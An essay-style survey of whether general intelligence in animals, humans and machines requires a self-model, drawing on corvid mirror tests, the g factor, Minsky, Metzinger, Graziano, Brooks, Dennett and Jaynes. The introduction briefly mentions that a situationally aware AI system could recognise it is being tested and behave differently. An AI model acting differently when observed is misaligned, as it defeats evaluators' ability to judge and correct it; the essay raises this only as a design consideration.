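# Whether General Intelligence in Humans and Animals Requires a Self-Model

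## What "general intelligence", "self-model" and "requires" mean here

Humans can learn chess, plumbing, law and cooking, and they can often work out what to do in situations that nobody has met before. They also represent themselves. A person knows roughly how wide her shoulders are, recognises her own face, notices when she has forgotten a name and remembers what she did last summer. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether an animal or a machine could solve almost any kind of problem without representing itself.

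Ravens show why the answer is not obvious. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, gave eight hand-raised ravens fifteen tasks on space, quantity, causes and social learning, including an apparatus the birds could work after watching a demonstration. On many of the tasks, the ravens scored much like adult chimpanzees and orangutans. Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues (2022), in *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species*, put a coloured mark on ten ravens where only a mirror could show it. None went for the mark, although ravens did try to remove marks they could see directly. So ravens solve new puzzles but, as far as this test can show, do not treat their mirror image as themselves. Vanhooland and colleagues leave open the possibility that ravens have a self-concept the test could not detect.

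The question has practical consequences for AI developers. If general intelligence requires a self-model, any generally intelligent system they build will represent itself, whether or not they planned that. If it doesn't, they could try to build a capable system that lacks situational awareness, which means knowing what it is, how it was made and what circumstances it is in, and using that knowledge. This choice affects safety because a system needs some of this knowledge to recognize, for instance, that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

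### General intelligence as breadth and as the g factor

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including new ones. The best-known definition of this kind comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who based it on features that recur in dozens of earlier definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) states it as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks it among the definitions closest to a consensus. Legg and Hutter's definition refers only to agents, goals and environments, so it applies to a crow or a computer program as easily as to a person.

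Researchers disagree about whether such a definition should mention limits on time and computing power. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter call adding them "either superfluous, or wrong". Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues take the opposite approach in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). They reason that every real agent has a limited brain or computer, so no agent can do everything, and breadth has to mean coverage of all tasks up to some level of difficulty. They illustrate this with two agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks. The first gets something right on every task but fails every item from one hidden subject area. The second solves the easy items reliably, does worse as the items get harder, and fails two tasks outright. The second agent is more general once difficulty is taken into account,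 although the first would seem broader judging only by how much the scores vary from task to task.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore measure both capability and generality. Capability is the area under the curve that plots an agent's success against difficulty, and generality is how compact that curve is, meaning how close it comes to a single steep fall. In their data, one human had higher generality but lower capability than one computer program on letter-series puzzles. Their experiments cover only what agents can already do, and the ability to learn new skills would need separate tests.

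Psychologists also use "general intelligence" for a statistical quantity. Early in the twentieth century Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test usually do well on others. The g factor is the statistical factor that captures how far scores on different cognitive tests rise and fall together. Factor analysis, the technique that extracts it, treats each score as the sum of a shared part and a specific part:

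x = λg + s

Here x is an individual's score on a test relative to the group average, g is that individual's standing on the shared factor, λ is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and s is the part of the score specific to that individual on that test. In humans, g typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test.

Two invented groups of four animals, with scores out of ten, show what g does and does not pick up.

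| Group | Animal | Maze | Memory | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One | B | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| One | C | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| One | D | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Two | E | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Two | F | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Two | G | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Two | H | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Two hypothetical groups of animals take tests of maze learning, memory and counting. In group one, an animal that does well in the maze also does well at memory and counting. Every pair of tests correlates above 0.9, and a factor analysis would find one strong shared factor, called g. In group two, an animal's maze score doesn't predict its memory score. Every correlation is exactly zero, so there is no g factor. Yet every animal in group two is good at all three tests, while one animal in group one can do almost nothing. Group one has a strong g because its members differ in their overall level.

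A g factor may not measure breadth, because it describes a population and depends on the tests used. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a population with a high g can still contain a few very narrow specialists. Three tests cannot measure ability in the domains they leave out, and testers usually drop very easy and very hard items because those do not distinguish between individuals. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016) find the evidence consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but they hold that interpreting a g factor as general intelligence still needs validation. What a mind needs to cope with many domains is a question about breadth, so a g factor in mice helps answer it only to the extent that someone shows that g tracks breadth.

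### Grades of self-model

A self-model is a system's representation of itself, which it uses to predict or control what it does. A tortoise has a weight, but it has a model of its weight only if something in its nervous system stands for that weight and guides its movements. The word "self" alone is too loose to help much here. *Looking for the Self* reproduces a list of twenty-five kinds of self, from the "cognitive self" to the "verbal self", and reports no consensus in cognitive neuroscience about what the word means. Four grades of self-model cover most of the evidence.

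The bodily self-model represents the position, size and movements of one's own body. For example, a man carrying a wide tray turns sideways before he reaches a narrow door. In 1988 the psychologist Ulric Neisser distinguished five kinds of self-knowledge, and the nearest equivalent among them is what he called the ecological self. *The ecological self in historical context* (1994) quotes his definition: "the self as perceived with respect to the physical environment". Neisser took the idea from J. J. Gibson's work on vision. When a person walks forward, the scene streams outward from the point she is heading for, so her view of the world also contains information about her own movement.

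An animal might steer by that streaming pattern without storing any description of its body. It would then have an ecological self but arguably no self-model, so which animals have bodily self-models depends partly on whether an ecological self counts as one. *Synthesizing the temporal self* treats the ecological self as broadly the same as a "minimal self", which consists of a sense of owning one's body and a sense of causing one's actions. It also mentions the view that all bilaterians (animals with a left and a right side, including worms) have such a self.

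The next grade is recognition of one's own image, as when a woman sees in a shop window that she has ink on her chin and rubs her own chin. *Toward a Glossary of Self-related Terms* (Morin, 2017) describes a disagreement among experts about what this ability involves. Some think an animal that recognises itself in a mirror is fully self-aware and can also think about other minds, while others think self-recognition requires only awareness of one's body.

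The next kind of self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mental states. A student who leaves an exam question for later because she senses that she does not know the answer is using metacognition, the monitoring or control of one's own thinking. This kind of knowledge corresponds to what Neisser called the private self, which appears when a person discovers that his conscious experiences are his alone. Autobiographical self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own past, as when a man who remembers missing a flight last year leaves home earlier this year. Neisser called this the extended self and based it on memory and anticipation. Together, these two kinds of self-knowledge make up the reflective self-model, a representation of one's own mental states, abilities or history as one's own.

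Morin instead sorts self-knowledge by whether other people can observe the aspect of the self it concerns. Appearance, behaviour and tone of voice are public aspects, while thoughts, emotions, goals and memories are private. On this scheme, the bodily grade is public and the two reflective grades are private. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, likewise equate the ecological self with public self-awareness, and on that reading they would credit worms and molluscs with public self-awareness.

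Recognizing one's own image is harder to classify as public or private self-awareness. An animal that matches the movements in the mirror to its own uses only public information. If it compares the reflection with a stored picture of its own face, Kohda and colleagues count it as privately self-aware. This stretches the term, because a face is a public aspect of the self in Morin's scheme, and a fish could store a picture of its face without representing any of its own thoughts. Evidence of a stored self-image therefore does not by itself show that an animal has a reflective self-model.

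Whether one grade of self-model depends on another is a matter for evidence, and the word "grades" is not meant to imply that it does. Neisser thought that the ecological self comes early, along with an interpersonal self that arises in contact with others, and that the remembered, private and conceptual selves follow. *Developmental Ecological Psychology meets organicist biology* reports this order, and also the objection of the philosopher Marjorie Grene, who rejected the division into separate selves. In *A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals*, Laurenzi, Raffone and colleagues (2025) treat the self as a pattern of dimensions, each of which comes in degrees, and regard none of them as necessary to the rest.

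### Self-models and consciousness

Many authors conflate self-representation with consciousness. Morin distinguishes them by where attention is directed. A conscious organism attends to its environment, while a self-aware one attends to itself. His example is a driver who gets home safely while thinking about something else. She responds to the road without being aware of herself as doing so. Morin suggests that most animals are conscious in this sense but not self-aware.

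He also holds that self-reflection, imagining one's future and thinking about other minds all require consciousness. But having a self-model, as defined above, does not establish that a creature is conscious, because the definition concerns only what a representation does. A factory robot that stores the lengths of its arm segments and computes where its gripper will land has a bodily self-model, whether or not it experiences anything. Similarly, evidence that an animal feels pain does not show that it has a reflective self-model. Laurenzi and colleagues describe self and consciousness as closely related but not synonymous.

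### Three senses of "requires"

Someone who claims that general intelligence requires a self-model could mean that no system can be generally intelligent without one. They could also mean that children, or the ancestors of an intelligent species, needed a self-model to become intelligent, even if they could do without it afterwards. Or they may have noticed only that the two usually occur together, as height and large feet do.

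A single person, animal or machine with general intelligence but no self-model would refute the claim that general intelligence is impossible without a self-model, however many others have both. Such a case is a dissociation, in which one ability is present and another is absent, showing that the first does not need the second. The absence of counterexamples proves much less, since every known intelligent creature might share a feature that intelligence does not need. The impossibility claim therefore needs support from an argument about agents in general.

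The same dissociation does not refute the claim of co-occurrence, just as one tall man with small feet does not refute the claim that tall people tend to have large feet. To refute it, researchers would have to measure both abilities in many individuals or species and find no tendency for them to occur together. Some evidence suggests that they do occur together. Vanhooland and colleagues cite a study in which chimpanzees that showed signs of recognising themselves in a mirror also did better on social tasks. They also cite work on children in whom self-recognition appears during the second year, along with imitation and helpful behaviour. Findings like these fit all three claims and do not distinguish between them, because general brain maturation, for example, could produce both abilities.

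Evidence that general intelligence came before a self-model can refute the historical claim. A child who copes with a wide range of new problems before showing any self-model would count against it, as would a lineage in which broad competence evolved first. An adult who keeps his intelligence after losing his self-model to a brain injury would not, because he may have needed the self-model only to develop that intelligence. A generally intelligent machine without a self-model would not either, because engineers may reach intelligence by a route that evolution did not take.

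Kohda and colleagues propose that private self-awareness may be a prerequisite for metacognition and for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others. If so, every animal with theory of mind has private self-awareness, but an animal can have private self-awareness without theory of mind. By the same logic, a fish that recognises itself and can do little else shows only that a self-model is not enough for general intelligence, which is consistent with the claim that general intelligence requires one.

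A clear case of general intelligence without a self-model is hard to find. The intelligence has to be broad, so one clever trick or a g factor is not enough. The missing self-model has to be of the grade in question, since a patient with no autobiographical memory may still have a good model of his body. Both findings should concern the same individual at the same time. The self-model also has to be absent, which a failed test does not establish. In mirror tests, cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish, scraped at a brown mark that resembled a parasite, but none of the ten fish that Kohda and colleagues describe with a blue or green mark did so. An experimenter who had used only blue and green would have wrongly concluded that the species fails. Ravens may or may not be a similar case, so the contrast between their puzzle-solving and their behaviour at the mirror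 does not establish that they have general intelligence without a self-model.

### Four views

The necessity view is that general intelligence cannot exist without a self-model, while the dispensability view is that it can. The minimal view is that general intelligence needs a bodily self-model but not a reflective one. The by-product view is that general learning tends to produce a self-model even where the tasks do not need one, so general intelligence and a self-model would usually occur together even though the intelligence did not depend on the self-model.

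## The view that general intelligence needs a self-model

Few writers say outright that general intelligence needs a self-model. Most support for the view comes from people who were explaining something narrower, such as planning, the experience of being someone, or how apes understand each other, and concluded that a self-model was part of the explanation. How much their arguments prove depends on which grade of self-model they require and on whether they show that a mind needs one or only does better with one.

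### Planning with oneself in the picture

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thought works like a scale model. He argued that a thinker translates an outside process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into an expectation or an action. An engineer can therefore find out whether a bridge will carry a train without building it. Craik compared this to Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds several oscillations together to match the rise and fall of the sea. The machine works like a tide in the respects that matter, though it looks nothing like one.

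An animal's future depends on what it does, so to predict that future it needs to represent its own actions. Kelvin's tide-predicting machine does not need to represent itself, because it does not affect the tide. Craik wrote that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality and "of its own possible actions" could try out alternatives in its head, pick the best one and react to situations before they arise.

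Craik claimed only that such an organism would act in a "fuller, safer, and more competent manner". He allowed that minds may work in other ways besides modelling, and he named symbolism, rather than "the self", as the essential feature of thought. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made the stronger claim in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965). He argued that really advanced problem-solving depends on planning, which means breaking a problem into parts and deciding how much effort each deserves. He concluded that a machine that plans must have some means of "representing and analyzing its own goals and resources".

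Suppose a hiker wants to reach a hut across a river before dark. She can wade across, jump between boulders or take a longer path over a bridge.

| Decision | What she needs to know about the route | What she needs to know about herself | Grade of self-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she wade? | The water is fast and 1.1 metres deep | Her hips are 0.9 metres from the ground | Bodily |
| Can she jump? | The widest gap is 1.8 metres | She can clear 1.5 metres with her pack on | Bodily, or reflective if she represents this as an ability of hers |
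| Is there time for the bridge? | The path is 6 kilometres long and the sun sets in two hours | She walks 4 kilometres an hour, so she needs an hour and a half | Bodily, or reflective as above |
| Is the bridge where she remembers it? | Her only evidence is a map she saw two years ago | She misremembered a turning yesterday | Reflective |
| Will she keep to the plan? | The path passes a tempting shallow stretch | She takes risks when she is tired | Reflective |

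Every decision combines a fact about the world with a fact about the hiker. Minsky also had the last kind in mind. In *Self-Models and Self-Consciousness*, a section of his later book *The Emotion Machine*, he imagines a woman called Joan using her ideas about her own competence to guess whether she can rely on herself to carry out a plan.

The argument that general intelligence requires a self-model is most persuasive for new problems. A hiker who has often fallen into one river may avoid jumping there because of what she has learned about the place. At a river she has never seen, she has to compare its width with how far she can jump. General intelligence includes coping with new problems, so learning which places to avoid is not enough. A self-model also makes it easier to adjust to changes in oneself. If the hiker sprains her ankle, she can revise one belief about how far she can jump,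 and her judgements about every river, wall and ditch change with it.

But the information could instead take the form of predictions about where the system will land for any gap and any attempted jump. These predictions would be correct for new rivers, but the 1.5-metre limit would be implicit in them rather than stored as a separate fact about the system. Theorems about agents bear on whether such a system still has a self-model.

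A planner may also have a goal without representing that it has one. The hiker needs to know where the hut is, but she does not need the thought "I want to get to the hut" until she has to weigh that aim against another, such as keeping her sleeping bag dry. Even then, a planner's model of its own goals and resources can be very limited. A chess program that divides its remaining minutes among its next moves represents one of its own resources, but it has no memory of its past and no representation of what it is. If Minsky's argument succeeds, it shows that a planner needs a reflective model of its own goals, resources and problem-solving, but not that it needs autobiographical memory or must recognise its own face.

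Minsky's argument also assumes, without proof, that planning is the key to advanced problem-solving. He introduced this claim with the words "in my view" and did not rule out other methods. He did address the worry that a model of oneself would have to contain a model of that model, and so on forever. He replied that the inner model can be much simpler than the whole, and the model inside it can be empty. Even a complete self-description is possible, because mathematicians can construct a Turing machine (an idealised computer) that prints a full description of itself and still carries out other computations. But a machine cannot analyse every step as it takes it, because it would never get past the first one.

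A recent attempt to turn Minsky's claim into mathematics is Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*. Chattopadhyay defines intelligence as the degree to which a system raises the probability of outcomes that are valid but would otherwise be rare. Being dry on the far bank is an example, since a hiker who wandered at random would seldom end up there. If such outcomes have probability δ without the system's influence and P with it, the system's "lift" is (P − δ)/δ. Two further quantities matter. Φ is the share of those good futures, measured by probability, that the system's internal simulation identifies, and α is the largest factor by which the system can raise the probability of a future it has identified. Chattopadhyay proves that

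lift ≤ (α − 1)Φ

The system can raise the total probability of the identified futures from Φδ to at most αΦδ. The other good futures start with a total probability of (1 − Φ)δ, which Chattopadhyay assumes the system cannot raise. Adding the two gives P ≤ δ + (α − 1)Φδ, and the bound follows. If α is 500 and the simulation identifies 40 percent of the good futures, the lift is at most about 200.

Chattopadhyay concludes that, under the stated assumptions, "recursive self-simulation" is necessary for high intelligence. The theorem supports a weaker claim, that the simulation must identify good futures accurately. Φ measures how many of them it identifies, and its value would be the same whether or not the simulation represented the system running it. The requirement for a self-model comes from an earlier premise, that an intelligent system must model the world and its own place in it. Chattopadhyay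 reasons that a sufficiently general model of the surroundings has to include the system because the system is part of them. A less general model might leave it out, as a street map leaves out the person reading it. The theorem also assumes that the system simulates futures and can promote only those it has identified, which excludes an animal whose inherited habits take it to the safe crossing without any simulation.

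### Metzinger's self-model theory

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has described in detail what a human self-model contains. His main subject is consciousness, and he wants to explain why people experience being someone. In *Précis*, Metzinger (2005) denies that selves exist as things in the world, but holds that some organisms carry a model of themselves. The conscious part of a person's model consists of her current bodily sensations, her emotional situation and the thinking she experiences herself as doing. Unconscious parts of the model can also influence her behaviour.

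People who have lost an arm often still feel one, and some feel that they can move it. Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, suggests that the brain keeps monitoring its commands to the missing arm, and that no signal from the arm contradicts them, so the arm stays in the self-model. Other patients feel a phantom arm that they cannot move. The neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran asked one of them, Philip, to put his healthy hand into a box with a mirror that made it look as if both hands were there. When Philip moved the healthy hand and watched the reflection, he felt the phantom move too, which shows that a change in what he saw had changed his model of his body.

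Philip experienced his brain's model of an arm as an actual arm. Metzinger calls this property transparency. The brain builds the self-model in stages, and introspection cannot reach the earlier ones, so a person finds only the finished content and takes it to be herself. On his account, this is also why people mistake the content of a representation for a thing and believe in selves.

Metzinger writes that when a person wakes up, her brain activates its self-model because she needs it to coordinate her senses with her movements, behave flexibly and control her body as a whole. He adds that self-models that respond to one another are the basic resource for empathy and for taking another person's perspective, and that ever better self-models were a precondition for complex societies. That last claim is about history, so it does not rule out a capable machine without a self-model.

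Metzinger's most direct argument for necessity is that a system with no stable representation of itself cannot represent how it stands to objects or to other agents. To judge that a cup is within my reach, for example, I have to represent both the cup and my reach. This is close to true by definition, because representing a relation between two things requires representing both. If coping with many domains requires judgements like this, the argument establishes that general intelligence needs a bodily self-model. It does not establish that the self-model must be conscious, as Metzinger's wording requires, because a robot's model of its own arm would be enough. He also describes a conceivable state, "Selfless Snapshot Consciousness", in which a system experiences a unified world with no self in it. Although this state is very limited and frozen in a single moment, it shows that his theory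 does not make a self-model a condition of all consciousness.

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, the attorney Subhomoy Bakshi (2026) lists twenty-three properties that artificial general intelligence would need, including a self-model. To qualify for the list, a property must be one that any general intelligence requires, not just one that humans happen to have. But Bakshi writes only that a self-model "may be structurally required for some forms of general intelligence", which falls short of that standard. In support, Bakshi cites Metzinger's account of conscious cognition and John Flavell's research on metacognition in children, both of which concern humans. Bakshi acknowledges that it is easy to mistake a human trait for a universal requirement, because humans are the only example of general intelligence available to study.

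### The attention schema

Attention is the process by which a brain strengthens some signals at the expense of others. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, argues that a brain needs a model of its attention to control it, much as it uses a rough model of the body, the body schema, to control the limbs. He calls the model of attention the attention schema.

A man at a noisy party is trying to follow a friend's story, and his brain is boosting the signals that carry her voice. His attention schema continually estimates where his attention is, how firmly it is fixed there and what is likely to pull it away. When someone drops a glass, his attention jumps to the noise. The schema updates to reflect the jump, and his brain compares the new state with his aim and brings his attention back to the story. The schema then updates again, and the cycle continues. Without the schema,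 he might discover the lapse only when he noticed that he could no longer follow the story.

The schema is useful because it is simple. It leaves out neurons and competing signals and depicts attention as a kind of inner grasp of an object. Graziano bases his theory of consciousness on this simplified picture, holding that when the man says he is aware of his friend's voice, he is reporting what the schema contains.

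Graziano predicts that if awareness is the brain's model of attention, people can sometimes attend to something without being aware of it, but they control their attention less well when they do. In 2016, his group reported that visual cues viewers did not consciously see still drew their attention, but that attention was less steady over time than attention to cues they did see. He also predicts that the brain uses overlapping machinery to model other people's attention, so damage to that machinery should affect both a person's own awareness and her understanding of what others are attending to.

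The theory calls for a narrow reflective self-model, one that represents a single mental process of the brain's own. An animal could have an attention schema without remembering its past or recognising its face. It is less certain that an animal needs one, because control does not always require a model. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by comparing the temperature with a setting, without a model of the boiler. Models help more when what they control responds slowly or is easily disturbed, as attention often is. The 2016 results fit this, since unaware viewers still attended, but less steadily. An argument for necessity would also have to show that every generally intelligent system has limited attention that it must steer, but Graziano's evidence comes from human brains.

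In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) combine the attention schema with several other theories of consciousness. The group includes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose definition of intelligence refers only to agents, goals and environments. The group argues that a general system has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, work out which of its abilities apply, check whether its approach is working and change it if it isn't. They say that world models and self-models are "likely to enhance" general intelligence, because a system can use them to simulate situations it has never met.

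Chandaria and colleagues also make claims that go beyond usefulness. They describe a system with self-models, metacognition and control of attention as looking very much like a "blueprint for general intelligence". Later they say one can derive metacognition as a requirement for any system that must monitor and adjust its own processing in new situations. This is nearly circular, since metacognition means monitoring one's own processing. To show necessity, they would have to show that no system can handle new situations without such monitoring. A system might instead try several strategies at once and keep whichever one works, judging them only by results in the world and never by its own state. Chandaria and colleagues call this part of their work speculative and contested. They also warn that theories of consciousness come mostly from research on humans and other mammals, so the features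 those theories identify may be associated with intelligence partly because of which minds researchers have studied.

### From the mirror to other minds

Gordon Gallup, the American psychologist who introduced the mark test with chimpanzees in 1970, argued for a self-model on different grounds. An animal that uses its reflection to find a mark on its own face must in some sense know whose face it is, and Gallup concluded that such an animal can become the object of its own attention. He went on to argue that an animal that can attend to itself can notice its own mental states and use its own experience to work out what others are experiencing. A woman who has been seasick, for example, can guess how a pale passenger on a ship feels.

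Gallup's reasoning bears on general intelligence only if a mind that cannot understand other minds falls short of generality. This premise has some merit, since teaching, bargaining and deceiving all depend on what other people know and want, and an agent that could not represent those things would do badly across a large part of human life. Minsky made a related point when he doubted that a creature could analyse others like it using anything much simpler than a model of its own problem-solving.

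Gallup's step from recognizing one's own face to knowing one's own mind is the hardest to defend. An animal that finds the mark by matching the mirror's movements to its own needs to represent only its body, not to have the reflective self-model that Gallup infers. His next step, from one's own mind to other minds, depends on whether introspection is the only way to understand them. A child who has never been seasick can learn by watching that pale passengers who grip the rail are often sick soon afterwards. Introspection may be quicker, particularly in situations the child has not seen before, without being the only route.

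If self-recognition implies an understanding of other minds, a self-model is enough for that understanding. The necessity view needs the reverse, that no animal understands other minds without a self-model. Gallup made both claims. He predicted that species that do not recognise themselves would also lack social strategies that depend on introspection, such as deliberate deception and sympathy. Kohda and colleagues keep only the second claim, proposing that theory of mind may depend on private self-awareness. A single species that clearly understood other minds and clearly had no reflective self-model would refute both versions of the second claim.

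## The view that high competence does without self-representation

Writers who doubt that intelligence needs self-representation have cited office robots, newly hatched cuckoos and the builders of the first cities. The abilities involved are much broader in some cases than in others, and the cases do not all lack the same grade of self-model.

### Brooks's layered robots

In the 1980s, most robot designers divided a robot's work into stages. One program turned camera images into a description of the room and the robot's position in it, another used the description to make a plan, and a third drove the motors. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought robots could do without the description. His *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) describes robots whose parts run in parallel, each linking perception directly to action instead of passing descriptions to the others.

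Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture. His first robot of this kind, Allen, had sonar sensors and three layers of control. The bottom layer kept Allen from hitting things. If the sonar detected an object straight ahead, a small program stopped the wheels. Another program treated every echo as a push away from the object that caused it, with nearer objects pushing harder, and steered Allen in the direction of the combined push. With only this layer running, Allen sat still in an empty room and moved away when somebody walked up.

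The middle layer made Allen wander. Every ten seconds or so, it added a pull in a random direction to the pushes from the sonar, and the wheels followed this sum instead of the bottom layer's command. The top layer selected a distant place, overrode the wandering and drove towards it. On the way, the bottom layer still swerved around chairs and people, and the top layer corrected the course afterwards. Brooks could add each layer to a robot that already worked. No part of Allen held an overall plan or had the job of describing Allen.

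A later robot, Herbert, roamed offices looking for drink cans to collect. One part of Herbert steered it until its arm faced a can. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning. In a conventional design, the steering part would have stored the robot's position in front of the can, and the arm's controller would have looked it up. Herbert needed no stored description of what its body was doing because it could check.

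Brooks's robots therefore cast doubt on the need for a bodily self-model as well as a reflective one. They may still have had fragments of a bodily self-model. To correct its course after a detour, for instance, Allen needed some estimate of how far it had moved and in which direction. Brooks also accepted some representation. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes his later clarification that a robot can contain "representations which are partial models of the world". But he rejected explicit representations of the robot's goals, which directly conflicts with Minsky's view that a machine that plans must represent its own goals.

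The robots show that a machine can get around an office without a central model of its body, but this falls far short of general intelligence. Herbert was unreliable, and there is no record of it ever finding, grasping and returning a can without a mistake. The upper layers interfered with the inner workings of the lower ones, which made the layers hard to design separately, and by the late 1990s no robot with this architecture had done better.

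Checking the body directly also requires the relevant part of the world to be present. Herbert could find out whether it fitted through a doorway by driving up to it. A hiker choosing her route the evening before cannot walk up to the river, so she has to compare its depth with what she knows about her own height. There may also be a more general limit, since a recent theorem implies that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model.

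### Dennett's competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities that work even though their owner does not understand them. He drew the idea from Darwin and from the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1868 a critic named MacKenzie complained that, according to Darwin, something completely ignorant could make a perfect machine. Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, accepts this description and thinks Darwin was right. Before Turing's work, "computers" were people, many with degrees in mathematics. Turing similarly showed that a machine could do their calculations by following simple rules, without knowing what arithmetic is.

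Dennett gives the example of the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs out of the nest. It has a good reason to do this, since it then gets all the food its foster parents bring, but it does not need to know the reason. If some chicks long ago tended to push at whatever lay beside them and others did not, the pushers would have got more food and survived more often, and their offspring would have inherited the tendency. After enough generations, nearly every chick would push out the eggs, though no bird had worked out why this was a good idea.

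Dennett uses the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason that explains a behaviour without anyone having represented it. He compares the sieve that a caddis fly larva uses to catch food in water with a lobster trap. They have similar features for similar reasons, but only the trap's makers have thought about the reasons. Learning can produce the same kind of ability within one lifetime. A cat shut in a box may paw at everything until it happens to hit the latch, and find the latch sooner the next time, without learning how latches work.

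The cuckoo chick does not need a representation of its own goals and reasons, which would be part of a reflective self-model. It may still need a bodily self-model, because its nervous system may keep track of where its back and legs are as it pushes an egg up the side of the nest and over the rim. Dennett's argument does not rule this out.

Pushing eggs out of a nest is also a very narrow skill. Dennett answers that skills accumulate. In a talk for Big Think, he says that comprehension results from having many competences and is not a separate source of them. This suggests that a general mind could consist entirely of parts that understand nothing. But Dennett also warns that the more competent a system becomes, the less persuasive it is to say that the system as a whole has no comprehension at all.

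Dennett makes an even larger exception for humans. In his later book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he contrasts a termite mound with the similar-looking church that Antoni Gaudí designed in Barcelona. No termite has a plan of the mound, but Gaudí thought the church out in advance, and Dennett attributes such foresight to language. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025) criticizes him for denying a foresighted designer in nature but accepting one in human affairs. If Gaudí's planning was also largely trial and error, human achievements give some support to the view that high competence does not need self-representation. Dennett's best examples of competence without comprehension come from animals with much narrower abilities than ours if he is right about Gaudí.

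### Jaynes and the first cities

The psychologist Julian Jaynes (1976) argued in *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* that people farmed, built cities and ran states for thousands of years before they became conscious. He dated the change in the Middle East to roughly 1000 BC.

Jaynes used "consciousness" to mean a kind of inner narration. When a man imagines tomorrow's job interview, for example, he pictures a scene, moves an inner stand-in for himself through it and fits it into the story of his life. Jaynes called this stand-in the analog "I". Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, from access-consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. Jaynes's consciousness is narrower than either and close to the reflective self-model.

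Julian Jaynes argued that people can do a great deal without narrating it to themselves. In *Consciousness and the Voices of the Mind*, a lecture printed in 1986, he suggests tossing two coins from hand to hand so that they cross in the air. People need about 15 to 20 tries to learn this, during which they are mostly aware of how clumsy they look. He also cites a 1901 experiment in which Karl Marbe asked professors trained in introspection to say which of two identical-looking weights was heavier. They gave answers but could find no conscious content in the judging. Jaynes concluded that there could once have been people who talked, learned and solved problems without ever introspecting.

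Such people would still have had to deal with new situations. When a modern driver gets a flat tyre, she thinks about what to do. Jaynes proposed that an early city dweller in a comparable situation heard a voice telling him what to do, which he took for a god's. The voice drew on the warnings and advice he had stored up over his life, and had worked out the answer without his awareness. Jaynes called this the bicameral mind, after a two-chamber legislature, because one part decided and the other obeyed. He thought such voices allowed towns to outgrow small hunting bands, since people could hear their chief's orders even when he was absent. In Mesopotamia, people put questions to wooden statues of gods and received instructions from them.

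Julian Jaynes's main evidence is the *Iliad*, whose earliest parts he thinks preserve an older mentality. Greek words that later refer to the mind have more concrete meanings there. *Psyche*, later the soul, is usually something like the blood or breath that a dying warrior loses. *Noos*, later the conscious mind, is closer to perception or a field of view. The heroes rarely deliberate, and gods start many of their actions. When Agamemnon explains why he took Achilles' captive mistress, he says, "Not I was the cause of this act, but Zeus", and Achilles accepts the explanation.

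An obvious objection is that the gods in the *Iliad* are a poetic device. Jaynes replied that the poets and their characters both take the gods for granted, and that one might as well say Joan of Arc told the Inquisition about her voices to make her story vivid. The comparison is weak, because Joan was testifying about herself, while the poets were singing about people who had lived centuries before them. Some passages contradict the theory. Achilles says that he hates a man who hides one thing in his heart and says another, and Hector talks to himself before his last fight. Jaynes treated these passages as later additions. Some Homeric scholars agreed that they were late, but this reply sets aside some of the best evidence against him.

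Other critics say that Jaynes confused consciousness with the concept of consciousness. People's blood circulated before anyone knew that it did, and likewise the Greeks could have introspected before they had words for it. According to OMNIKA, a 2022 conference paper reports that the *Iliad* has much less mental language than the *Odyssey*, but a change in vocabulary alone would produce the same result. Jaynes answered that consciousness and the concept of it are the same, as they are with baseball and money, since coins would be only pieces of metal without the concept of money.

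His answer is plausible for some parts of the reflective self-model. Telling one's life story may be a practice that children learn from adults, and it might not exist in a culture without words for it. His answer is much less plausible for the sense that one has forgotten a name, which does not seem to depend on having a theory of memory. Jaynes's own evidence also shows the risk of inferring a missing representation from a missing word. He pointed out that Homer has words for the parts of the living body but none for the whole. By the same reasoning, Homeric warriors would have had no model of their whole bodies, yet they could throw and dodge spears.

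Philosophers disagree about how seriously to take Jaynes's theory. Block (1977), in *Was Man Really Unconscious for Centuries?*, reads Jaynes's "consciousness" as usually meaning the ability to think, plan, want, hope and deceive. It is hard to believe that the builders of Mesopotamia lacked that ability. Block also notes that Jaynes denied consciousness to the Incas mainly because the Spanish conquered them so easily. Jan Sleutels, in *Greek Zombies*, defends the theory against the charge of absurdity and argues that it deserves more serious attention than it usually gets. Jaynes admitted that the highly developed culture of Sumer challenged his theory.

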